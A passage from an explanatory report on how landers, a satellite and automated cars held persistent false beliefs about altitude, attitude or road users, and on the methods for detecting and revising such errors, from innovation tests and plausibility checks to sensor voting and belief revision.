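Swapping the two rules would probably have saved only HAKUTO-R. If its software had readmitted the rangefinder after five seconds, as Schiaparelli's did with its radar, the altitude estimate would probably have been corrected, because nothing suggests that HAKUTO-R's attitude estimate was wrong. If Schiaparelli's software had excluded the radar, the lander would have had to descend on inertial data alone, with an attitude error of 165 degrees. A fixed rule to trust or distrust the altimeter therefore cannot cover both cases.

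The engineers of both landers had prepared only for disagreements caused by a faulty altimeter. Tolker-Nielsen states that Schiaparelli's failure analysis considered only radar faults and that its software treated the attitude as perfect.

Schiaparelli also had plenty of evidence that its belief was impossible. An altitude cannot be negative or drop from 3.7 km to below zero in a second. If the lander had really been nearly upside down, its radar would have pointed at the sky and should not have received echoes from the ground. HAKUTO-R had a similar but weaker clue, since a vehicle standing on the surface does not keep sinking.

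### What the Schiaparelli inquiry recommended

The board named four root causes:

- The model of the parachute predicted much gentler motion than the lander experienced.
- The saturation flag stayed up too long, and the navigation software handled saturation badly.
- The engineers had not analysed possible failures thoroughly enough or made the design robust to them.
- The project had managed its subcontractors poorly and accepted hardware without adequate checks. Nobody recorded how long the flag lasted when the unit was delivered, and nobody tested its behaviour in saturation afterwards.

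The inertial unit had worked as built. It sat away from the lander's centre of gravity, so its accelerometers also measured the effects of the rotation, and their readings agreed well with those from the gyroscopes.

As with HAKUTO-R, the simulations had left out the event that led to the crash. Engineers had tested the descent with Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a simulation many times under randomly varied conditions. Their parachute model omitted the pulsing of a canopy's area at supersonic speed, which the board found could by itself explain the high rotation rates. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the gyroscope's range in many of the simulated descents. Because Monte Carlo analysis cannot reveal the effects of physics missing from the model, the board asked for separate worst-case analyses.

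Tolker-Nielsen calls the flag's duration the fundamental cause and says the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds. The other weaknesses would then probably have gone unnoticed. But the board believed a landing might still have been possible after the attitude estimate went wrong. The radar's beams could have measured the lander's tilt from the vertical, and a suitable backup mode could have used that measurement to land.

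Several of the board's sixteen recommendations follow from this. The board wanted the software to check the attitude, the sign of the altitude and how fast the altitude changes, and to compare the descent with the timeline expected before the flight. It also wanted backup modes for landing with degraded information, since a check helps little if the software has nothing else to try. For the follow-up mission, then planned for 2020, it suggested ignoring the inertial unit while the parachutes opened and making full use of a second unit.

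The board also warned about money and deadlines. Constant funding shortages had led the project to drop its backup electronics partway through development, and pressure to meet a launch window that opens only every 26 months had encouraged shortcuts in the software that detects and handles faults.

### ispace's changes and its second crash

After the 2023 crash, ispace said it would change the software and widen the range of its landing simulations. Its next lander, RESILIENCE, crashed on the Moon on 6 June 2025. It also lacked the altitude information it needed, but for a different reason.

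RESILIENCE had too little evidence of its altitude before it crashed. Its rangefinder returned no valid measurements until the lander was about a kilometre up and falling too fast to stop, according to Moon Monday. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives the last transmitted figures as an altitude of 193 m and a speed of 42 m/s, less than five seconds from the ground. ispace (2025) attributed the crash to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the landing software. The rangefinder had probably deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. The supplier had discontinued the model used on HAKUTO-R, so RESILIENCE carried a different one.

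By that account, RESILIENCE did not have a persistent false belief, since no correct readings reached the software in time for it to reject them. *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that company officials also said the software fixes made after the first crash had worked. The flight was a weak test of those fixes, because the rangefinder supplied no readings for most of the descent and the software had little chance to mishandle a sudden jump in them.

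A later review looked for causes beyond the rangefinder. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations, including more resources for testing, better selection of suppliers, and better design and validation of the functions that detect and isolate faults. The task force was only partly external, since it included several ispace employees and a Draper manager alongside specialists from NASA, ESA and the Japanese space agency JAXA.

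The task force also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander compares its view of the ground with a stored map. This addresses the 2023 failure more directly than the 2025 one, because a lander that can locate itself over a crater rim can anticipate a jump in its altitude. ispace plans to install such a system, combine its testing and flight operations in one unit, and set up a committee to assess technical risks independently of management strategy.

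### Hitomi rejects its star tracker

Hitomi, a Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, suffered a very similar failure in orbit on 26 March 2016. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) describes a Kalman filter that combined readings from gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera used to determine a satellite's orientation from the positions of stars. The filter also estimated the gyroscopes' bias, a small constant error in the measured rotation rate, so the software could subtract it.

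After each turn towards a new target, the filter restarted with a high gain, and its bias estimate briefly became far too large. Star-tracker readings normally corrected the estimate soon afterwards, but this time the tracker apparently stopped providing them just after the restart, which left the estimate at 21.7 degrees per hour. The satellite was not rotating, but the software subtracted the false bias and calculated that it was. The software then used the satellite's reaction wheels (spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft) to counter the rotation it had calculated, which made the satellite rotate at about 22 degrees per hour.

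The star tracker was working again about four minutes after the restart, but the software ignored any star-tracker reading that differed from its own estimate by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error had passed that limit in under three minutes. The limit did not widen as time passed without an accepted reading, and the discrepancy kept growing. Telemetry confirms that the software was still rejecting the correct readings hours later.

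According to JAXA, the 1-degree rule existed because star trackers occasionally produce bad readings and the gyroscopes were fairly accurate on their own. The designers had considered an automatic alarm for long periods without accepted readings, but they left the monitoring to ground operators and did not communicate the procedure well enough. A sun sensor could have exposed the error, because the solar panels were turning away from the Sun. The software did not use it for this purpose because the sensor's accurate field of view was narrower than the range of angles in normal observation, and the project wanted to avoid needless interruptions.

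The rotation continued for about six hours, until the reaction wheels neared their limit and the satellite switched to an emergency mode that was meant to turn the panels back to the Sun using thrusters. But an operator had entered some thruster settings with the wrong sign weeks earlier, and nobody had checked them in a simulator. The thrusters spun the satellite faster and faster until its solar panels broke off.

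## How have automated cars acted on a wrong picture of the road?

An automated car has to estimate its own position and speed and what other road users are doing. For each object it detects, its software keeps a track, a record of the object's label, past positions and predicted path. Even when the sensors work, the software can hold a false belief about what an object is or where it is going.

Persistent false beliefs contributed to a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and another in San Francisco in 2023. Investigators used the cars' data to reconstruct both to a fraction of a second. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since had several incidents that look similar, but much less about them is public. Most of the public information comes from recall filings, which manufacturers send to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find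 a safety defect. For an automated car, a "recall" usually means a software update.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, from left to right as seen from the car, where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

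The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the software's record of the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response to her |
|---|---|---|---|
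| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and following the lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
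| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

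The software predicted an object's path from its label and its past positions. It used the label to assign a typical goal, so it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as newly discovered.

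This removed the best evidence of where the woman was going. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, she would have moved about 6 m, or more than one and a half traffic lanes, in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency. But at 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had labeled her a "bicycle" for only a tenth of a second. She would have moved 14 cm in that time, which is little evidence of her direction. The software predicted that the bicycle would travel along its lane, as bicycles usually do.

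The label for her changed repeatedly, but until 1.5 seconds before impact the system always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. This false belief persisted for about four seconds. The program in the door example that deletes its record after every third reading fails for the same reason.

Even with the correct label, the software might not have predicted the crossing. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only if the label stayed the same from one reading to the next. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians who crossed this way.

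At 1.5 seconds, the software made its last wrong prediction. It treated the woman as standing still and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three tenths of a second later, she was blocking that route too.

### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if it required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the strength of gravity, or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

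Action suppression therefore had the same purpose as a validation gate, and a similar drawback. In Tempe the hazard was real, and the car travelled nearly 19 m during the delay. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case, the software was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to make the collision less severe.

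Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little, because the software also limited how fast braking could increase. At 5 m/s² per second, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its full permitted braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking at once, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and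 cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The limits on Uber's response therefore probably mattered a great deal, even though its software held the wrong belief for so long.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She had looked down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

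### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. Uber also had the software consider that pedestrians might cross outside a crosswalk, removed action suppression, and let braking build up four times as fast. The new version braked hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision, and the Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on.

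Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with its software from September 2018. This version correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian from 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and braked in time to prevent the crash. The simulation doesn't show how much the preserved history contributed, because with the right label that early, the software may not have needed to carry her positions across a change of label.

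Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it was then testing on a single one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped underneath. She suffered severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) assembles a timeline from an external investigation that Cruise commissioned.

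| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman in the next lane | Kept its speed |
| −2.0 | She was still close to the Nissan | Dropped her track, then regained it intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Let the speed rise slightly |
| −0.25 | She was directly ahead | Commanded braking and steering |
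| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph | Classed the impact as a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Continued braking |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stopped | Prepared to pull over |
| 1.83 | The robotaxi moved again and dragged her | Continued to pull over |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun | Registered a loss of traction |
| 5.8 | The robotaxi was still moving | Entered a degraded mode and slowed |
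| 8.8 | The robotaxi stopped for good, after about 20 feet | Had not recognised a trapped person |

The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. Almost two seconds before the impact, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. A camera on the robotaxi captured the impact, and less than a second later the software stopped tracking her.

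The robotaxi finally braked for an unidentified obstacle in its lane, which its software treated as a possible person. By then, the software was no longer reliably tracking the pedestrian. This precaution was sensible but came too late. According to Koopman, the robotaxi could have avoided her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane.

The lost track then caused the software to misclassify the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection program that chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic, based on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed. The program relied on what the car had been tracking just before impact, when the car's own body hid much of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. It classified the collision as a side impact and made the car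 pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state out of traffic.

The robotaxi stood still for about 0.05 seconds, which left almost no time to gather new evidence. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see from the video that the woman had landed on the hood, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the software's recent history was enough to indicate a possible collision with a pedestrian, and that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's approval before moving. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. Koopman thinks such errors are inevitable and the design should have tolerated them.

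### Wheel slip ends the movement

The car kept receiving evidence of the trapped woman while it dragged her. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Her body also resisted the car's motion, so the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph while the car moved at no more than 7.7 mph.

The software interpreted the spinning wheel as a problem with the car's ability to move, so it entered a degraded mode and brought the car to a gradual stop. Without that response, the car might have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet. A separate check on the wheels triggered the stop, and the software never corrected its false belief about what lay under the car.

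On 2 November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of 950 driverless systems and wrote that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. It said the defect could arise when a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. But in Koopman's reconstruction, the woman was at least partly on the hood at impact. A fix designed only for people lying on the road might miss other ways that people end up underneath a car.

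Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for any one car, but a fleet of 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have such a collision once every three and a half months to three years.

### Two Waymo cars hit the same truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the middle turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where a Waymo car approaching from behind hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

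Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the tow truck, as a towed vehicle normally would. Waymo does not state what path the software predicted, or whether the prediction stayed wrong while the pickup visibly departed from it. Both cars had a persistent false belief if the prediction stayed wrong during that time, but they only made the same brief error if it went wrong at the last moment.

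Both cars ran the same software, so the second collision was no great coincidence. If two human drivers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misjudging such a pickup, and their errors were independent, both would misjudge it about one time in a million. Two cars with the same individual error rate but identical software are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene, so the chance that both misjudge it is much closer to one in a thousand. For the same reason, a second car's agreement with the first is only weak evidence that the first is right.

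Because the cars share a model, a rare scene can also cause several of them to make errors, and the number depends on how many pass before someone intervenes. The company can correct every car with one update, but it usually needs days to write, test and install it. Waymo's second car arrived within minutes of the first, while the company began installing its fix nine days after the two collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

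### Closed freeway lanes

Larger groups of incidents followed in 2026, when Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one such incident in Phoenix on 11 April and five more there on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

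Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first involves a false belief about the road, while the second is a bad decision. Waymo states that the cars at the Phoenix ramps did not recognise the closure signs. The public record describes what the seven Bay Area cars did, but Waymo does not say which cause applied to them, so it is unclear whether their software had a false belief about the road.

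A car that enters a construction zone by mistake should soon detect more cones, machinery or workers. According to the filing, the defective software could keep the car driving at speed inside the zone. The remedy included slowing down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, which suggests that the earlier software did not respond strongly enough to partial evidence. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car already inside one. The company resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

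The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the new recall documents that Waymo cars had eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo released another software update to make its cars encounter closed lanes less often, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

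The problem recurred, so neither update solved it, though either may have reduced it. Judging that would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars had passed correctly before and after each update.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its reasons included construction zones near Burlingame and an attempt to pass a Highway Patrol cruiser that was deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder during that attempt. These accounts describe only the car's behaviour, so the software may have mistaken the cruiser for an ordinary slow vehicle, or identified it as a police car and still tried to pass.

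Waymo soon suspended freeway trips nationwide, and on 19 November it filed a new recall over closed lanes. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One press report gave 3,871, the figure from the earlier recall. The immediate remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while Waymo worked on a software fix.

### Police hand signals

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, also covering 4,488 vehicles, because its cars had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already installed a software fix.

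The public accounts of this defect again describe only behaviour, which several explanations would fit. The software may never have recognised the officer's gesture. It may have recognised it, stopped the car and then lost track of the instruction, much as Cruise's software lost track of the pedestrian. Or it may have interpreted the gesture correctly but given priority to a green light.

An earlier recall concerned a bad decision rather than a false belief. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes cars that could detect a flooded road and slow down, but not stop.

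### School buses

US drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo has disclosed part of how its software made those decisions.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software normally avoids obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With this release, a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the route.

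The lights and the stop arm were strong evidence that the bus was not about to leave, and the car had already stopped for them. It drove on because it falsely believed it was in the way, and a rule gave this belief priority over the signals. Waymo's fix changed the priority, so that a car no longer moves out of the way when it should stay stopped for a bus. As described, the fix stops the car from acting on the false belief but may not prevent the belief from forming.

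Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

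A person can also give a car a false belief. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody on board stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin on 12 January 2026. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

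The car was right to stop and ask, but its software acted on a single wrong answer even though the signals that had made it stop were still there. The November fix could not have prevented this by changing the priority of staying stopped, because the car had been told there was no active school bus to stop for.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents that prompted it happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the fix failed or what caused the later incidents. Possible causes include the original defect and wrong answers from remote assistants.

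Earlier in the investigation, NHTSA had asked Waymo for information on any case of a car passing a school bus with its stop arm extended. Such cases could have any of these causes, so counting them cannot show which false belief, if any, led to each one.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo responded to the query by pointing out that it had received no citations since March. However, not every incident leads to a citation. The first known case of the original defect, on 22 September 2025, did not, and Waymo found it only through its own monitoring.

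## How can a system notice the error and decide which belief to give up?

The landers, Hitomi and the Cruise robotaxi all received readings that did not fit their estimates. One odd reading means little, since even a good sensor sometimes produces one, but a run of them is strong evidence of an error. Finding the source of the error is harder, because a conflict between a sensor and an estimate can look the same whichever is wrong.

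### Adding up the innovations

A validation gate tests each reading alone, but an estimator can detect smaller errors by combining many readings. It adds up the ratio that the gate tests, which is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance, known as the normalised innovation squared. If the filter's assumptions hold and each reading is a single number, this ratio averages 1, so ten readings add up to about 10. Their sum follows a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom and exceeds 18.3 only 5% of the time. According to *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021), an average above 1 indicates that the estimator is overconfident or biased, and an average below 1 indicates that it is too cautious.

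Suppose an error in the estimate shifts every innovation by 1.5 standard deviations. Each reading has about a 7% chance of falling outside a three-sigma gate, so the gate accepts all ten readings about half the time. But the average squared innovation rises from 1 to 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the sum of ten squared innovations averages 32.5 and passes the 18.3 threshold about 93% of the time.

A machine can run this test while it operates. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with a test of the estimate's actual error, which requires knowing the true state and so needs a simulator or an external reference.

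Squaring each innovation discards its sign, but the sign is useful when the errors all point the same way. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) averages the signed innovations over a sliding window, then squares the average, multiplies it by the number of readings and divides by the predicted variance. In the example above, the result averages 23.5 against a 95% threshold of 3.8, and the test detects the error more than 99% of the time. Both thresholds assume that errors are independent and follow a bell curve. If they don't, the cable paper recommends setting the threshold from recorded data.

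The test has to include the readings that the gate rejects. As Or showed, innovations from accepted readings alone look too small, and during a complete lockout there are no accepted readings to test. Trackers can also hide errors when several readings fall inside the gate. The software usually picks the one nearest to its prediction, and Or proves that this shrinks the recorded innovations further.

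A simple alternative is to count rejections and raise an alarm after several in a row. A three-sigma gate would reject three independent good readings in a row only about once in 50 million tries. Hitomi's software rejected its star tracker's readings for hours without triggering such an alarm.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor that ran a 5% test every second would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer, but the monitor then needs more readings to detect a real error. The table shows how many readings the signed test needs to detect a constant error 90% of the time.

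| Chance of a false alarm per test | Average time between false alarms, at one test a second | Readings needed, innovations shifted by 1.5 standard deviations | Readings needed, innovations shifted by 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 seconds | 5 | 43 |
| 0.1% | 17 minutes | 10 | 84 |
| One in a million | 12 days | 17 | 153 |

Making false alarms 50,000 times rarer takes less than four times as many readings, which is worthwhile when the error is large. Small errors take many readings to detect. At ten readings a second, 153 readings take about 15 seconds, and a car or a lander may not have that long.

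False alarms are also hard to count. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that if a machine intervenes after an alarm and no failure follows, the alarm was not necessarily false. Testers need separate evidence of whether anything was wrong.

### Plausibility checks

A machine can also check whether its beliefs are physically possible. The Schiaparelli inquiry called for such checks on altitude and attitude. A car can check its beliefs about other road users in the same way, since a pedestrian 20 m ahead cannot vanish.

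*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) turns one such rule into a monitor for a simulated car's pedestrian detector. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of camera frames. In one run, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

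Yang and Wang ran 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of them, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6%. These figures probably overstate how well the monitor works, because Yang and Wang defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checks and measured false alarms only in easy conditions.

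In both cases the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue, but a car could apply that rule only if it already knew the object was a pedestrian. Consistency rules are better at catching beliefs that keep changing. A limit on label changes would probably have flagged the woman in Tempe more than two seconds before the impact.

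### Monitors for learned perception

Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict when another network has made a mistake. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a network that detects objects in lidar data. The monitor takes as input a summary of the detector's internal activity over four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. It predicts whether the detector has missed or badly misplaced a road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car.

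The detector made such an error in about 15% of the test frames. The last column of the table is calculated from that share and the two measured rates.

| Share of faulty frames caught | Share of sound frames that raise a false alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 18% |

To catch 95% of the faulty frames, the monitor has to raise an alarm in almost four frames out of five, which is too often for a car to brake each time. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight additional signal, not a standalone safety mechanism. The detector's own confidence was a worse guide to which frames were faulty than guessing, probably because crowded scenes contain more missed objects and more objects that are easy to detect.

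Researchers often score such monitors by AUROC, the probability that the monitor assigns a higher risk score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor scored 0.704, and a version that used only one frame scored 0.686, so using multiple frames helped slightly.

A monitor may not need a network's internal activity to predict its errors. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict when a driving planner's path would be off by more than 2 m on average. A monitor that read the planner's internal activity scored 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal activity brought no clear improvement. They found the same pattern in a network that maps lanes, where the corresponding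 scores were 0.780 and 0.825.

These scores are much higher than those of Yatbaz and colleagues, but the tasks differ. A monitor can examine a bad path or a distorted lane in the output, while a missed pedestrian may leave no trace there.

### Independent sensors with shared faults

A second sensor can reveal an error that is hard to see in the first sensor's readings. If an altimeter drifts slowly, a filter that accepts its readings drifts with it, so the innovations (the differences between measured and predicted values) stay small. Comparing the altimeter with another one would expose the drift.

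The comparison misses the error when both sources make it, as the two Waymo cars in Phoenix did. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives the example of two object classifiers that learned from similar data and assign the same wrong label, so the test finds no disagreement.

Even a small overlap in the causes of two sensors' errors can make them fail together much more often. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss about one pedestrian in 10,000. If a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a shared cause, such as heavy rain, both miss about one in 900. Comparing the two sensors doesn't reveal these shared misses, because their outputs agree.

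*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle monitor that compares different kinds of perception model. The monitor detected inconsistencies between them, but the evaluation was qualitative and did not test the planned automatic switch to a fallback system.

### Finding the faulty source

Antonante and colleagues distinguish between fault detection, which means finding that something is wrong, and fault identification, which means finding what is wrong. If a lidar reports three obstacles and a camera reports two in the same area, at least one of them is wrong. The camera may have missed an obstacle, or the lidar may have reported one that isn't there, and comparing the two reports isn't enough to tell which happened.

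A third source makes a vote possible. With sources A, B and C, the software can make three comparisons:

| What is wrong | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| A | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| B | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| C | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| B and C, with the same error | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

The comparisons come out the same when A alone is wrong as when B and C share an error. In the latter case, a vote would discard the only correct source. The vote is therefore reliable only if at most one of the three is wrong. Antonante and colleagues adapt a general limit from research on multiprocessor computers: to identify up to k faults with certainty among N possible ones, a system needs

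k ≤ (N − 1) / 2

and enough comparisons between the sources. Three sources allow for one fault and five allow for two. Two sources allow for none.

HAKUTO-R had two sources for its altitude, and its designers had decided in advance which one to trust. A fixed order of trust often works well. Antonante and colleagues tested several ways to identify faults in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, using simulated scenes such as an overturned truck or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. A method that weighed all the comparisons between sources using learned probabilities identified faults with 93.3% accuracy. Always blaming the less trusted of two disagreeing sources was 92.4% accurate, a difference too small to matter with 165 test cases. But a fixed order gives the wrong answer whenever the trusted source is at fault, however long the conflict lasts.

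A machine with only two sources can sometimes resolve a disagreement between them if it keeps monitoring both. A broken rangefinder often returns erratic or frozen values, while a working one above a crater floor returns values that keep falling as the lander descends. Suppose that when the reading jumps, the software rates a broken rangefinder as 1,000 times as likely as a cliff, and that each later reading that matches the descent is ten times as likely to come from a working rangefinder as from a broken one. After three such readings, the two explanations are equally likely. After six, the cliff is 1,000 times as likely. This works only if the software keeps using the readings and includes a cliff among its possible explanations.

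### The theory of belief revision

Logicians and computer scientists study the choice of which belief to give up under the name of belief revision. The best-known theory dates from 1985 and takes its name, AGM, from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It represents beliefs as sentences that an agent simply accepts, without probabilities. Delgrande, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors*, lists the theory's eight postulates. In plain words, they come to this:

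- The agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.
- It believes the new information. This is the success postulate.
- If the new information is compatible with its beliefs, the agent adds it, along with whatever follows, and gives up nothing.
- Its beliefs stay consistent unless the new information contradicts itself.
- The wording of the information makes no difference.
- Learning two things together has the same result as learning one and then adding the other, as long as the second is compatible with what the agent believes after the first.

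The postulates don't determine which old beliefs the agent should give up. To choose, the agent needs a ranking of all possible states of the world from most to least plausible. When it learns something, it finds the most plausible states that fit the new information and believes whatever is true in all of them. Delgrande cites a proof by Katsuno and Mendelzon that every method satisfying the eight postulates is equivalent to a ranking of this kind. An agent gives up a belief more readily if the belief is false in some fairly plausible state than if it is false only in far-fetched ones.

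### The missing cup

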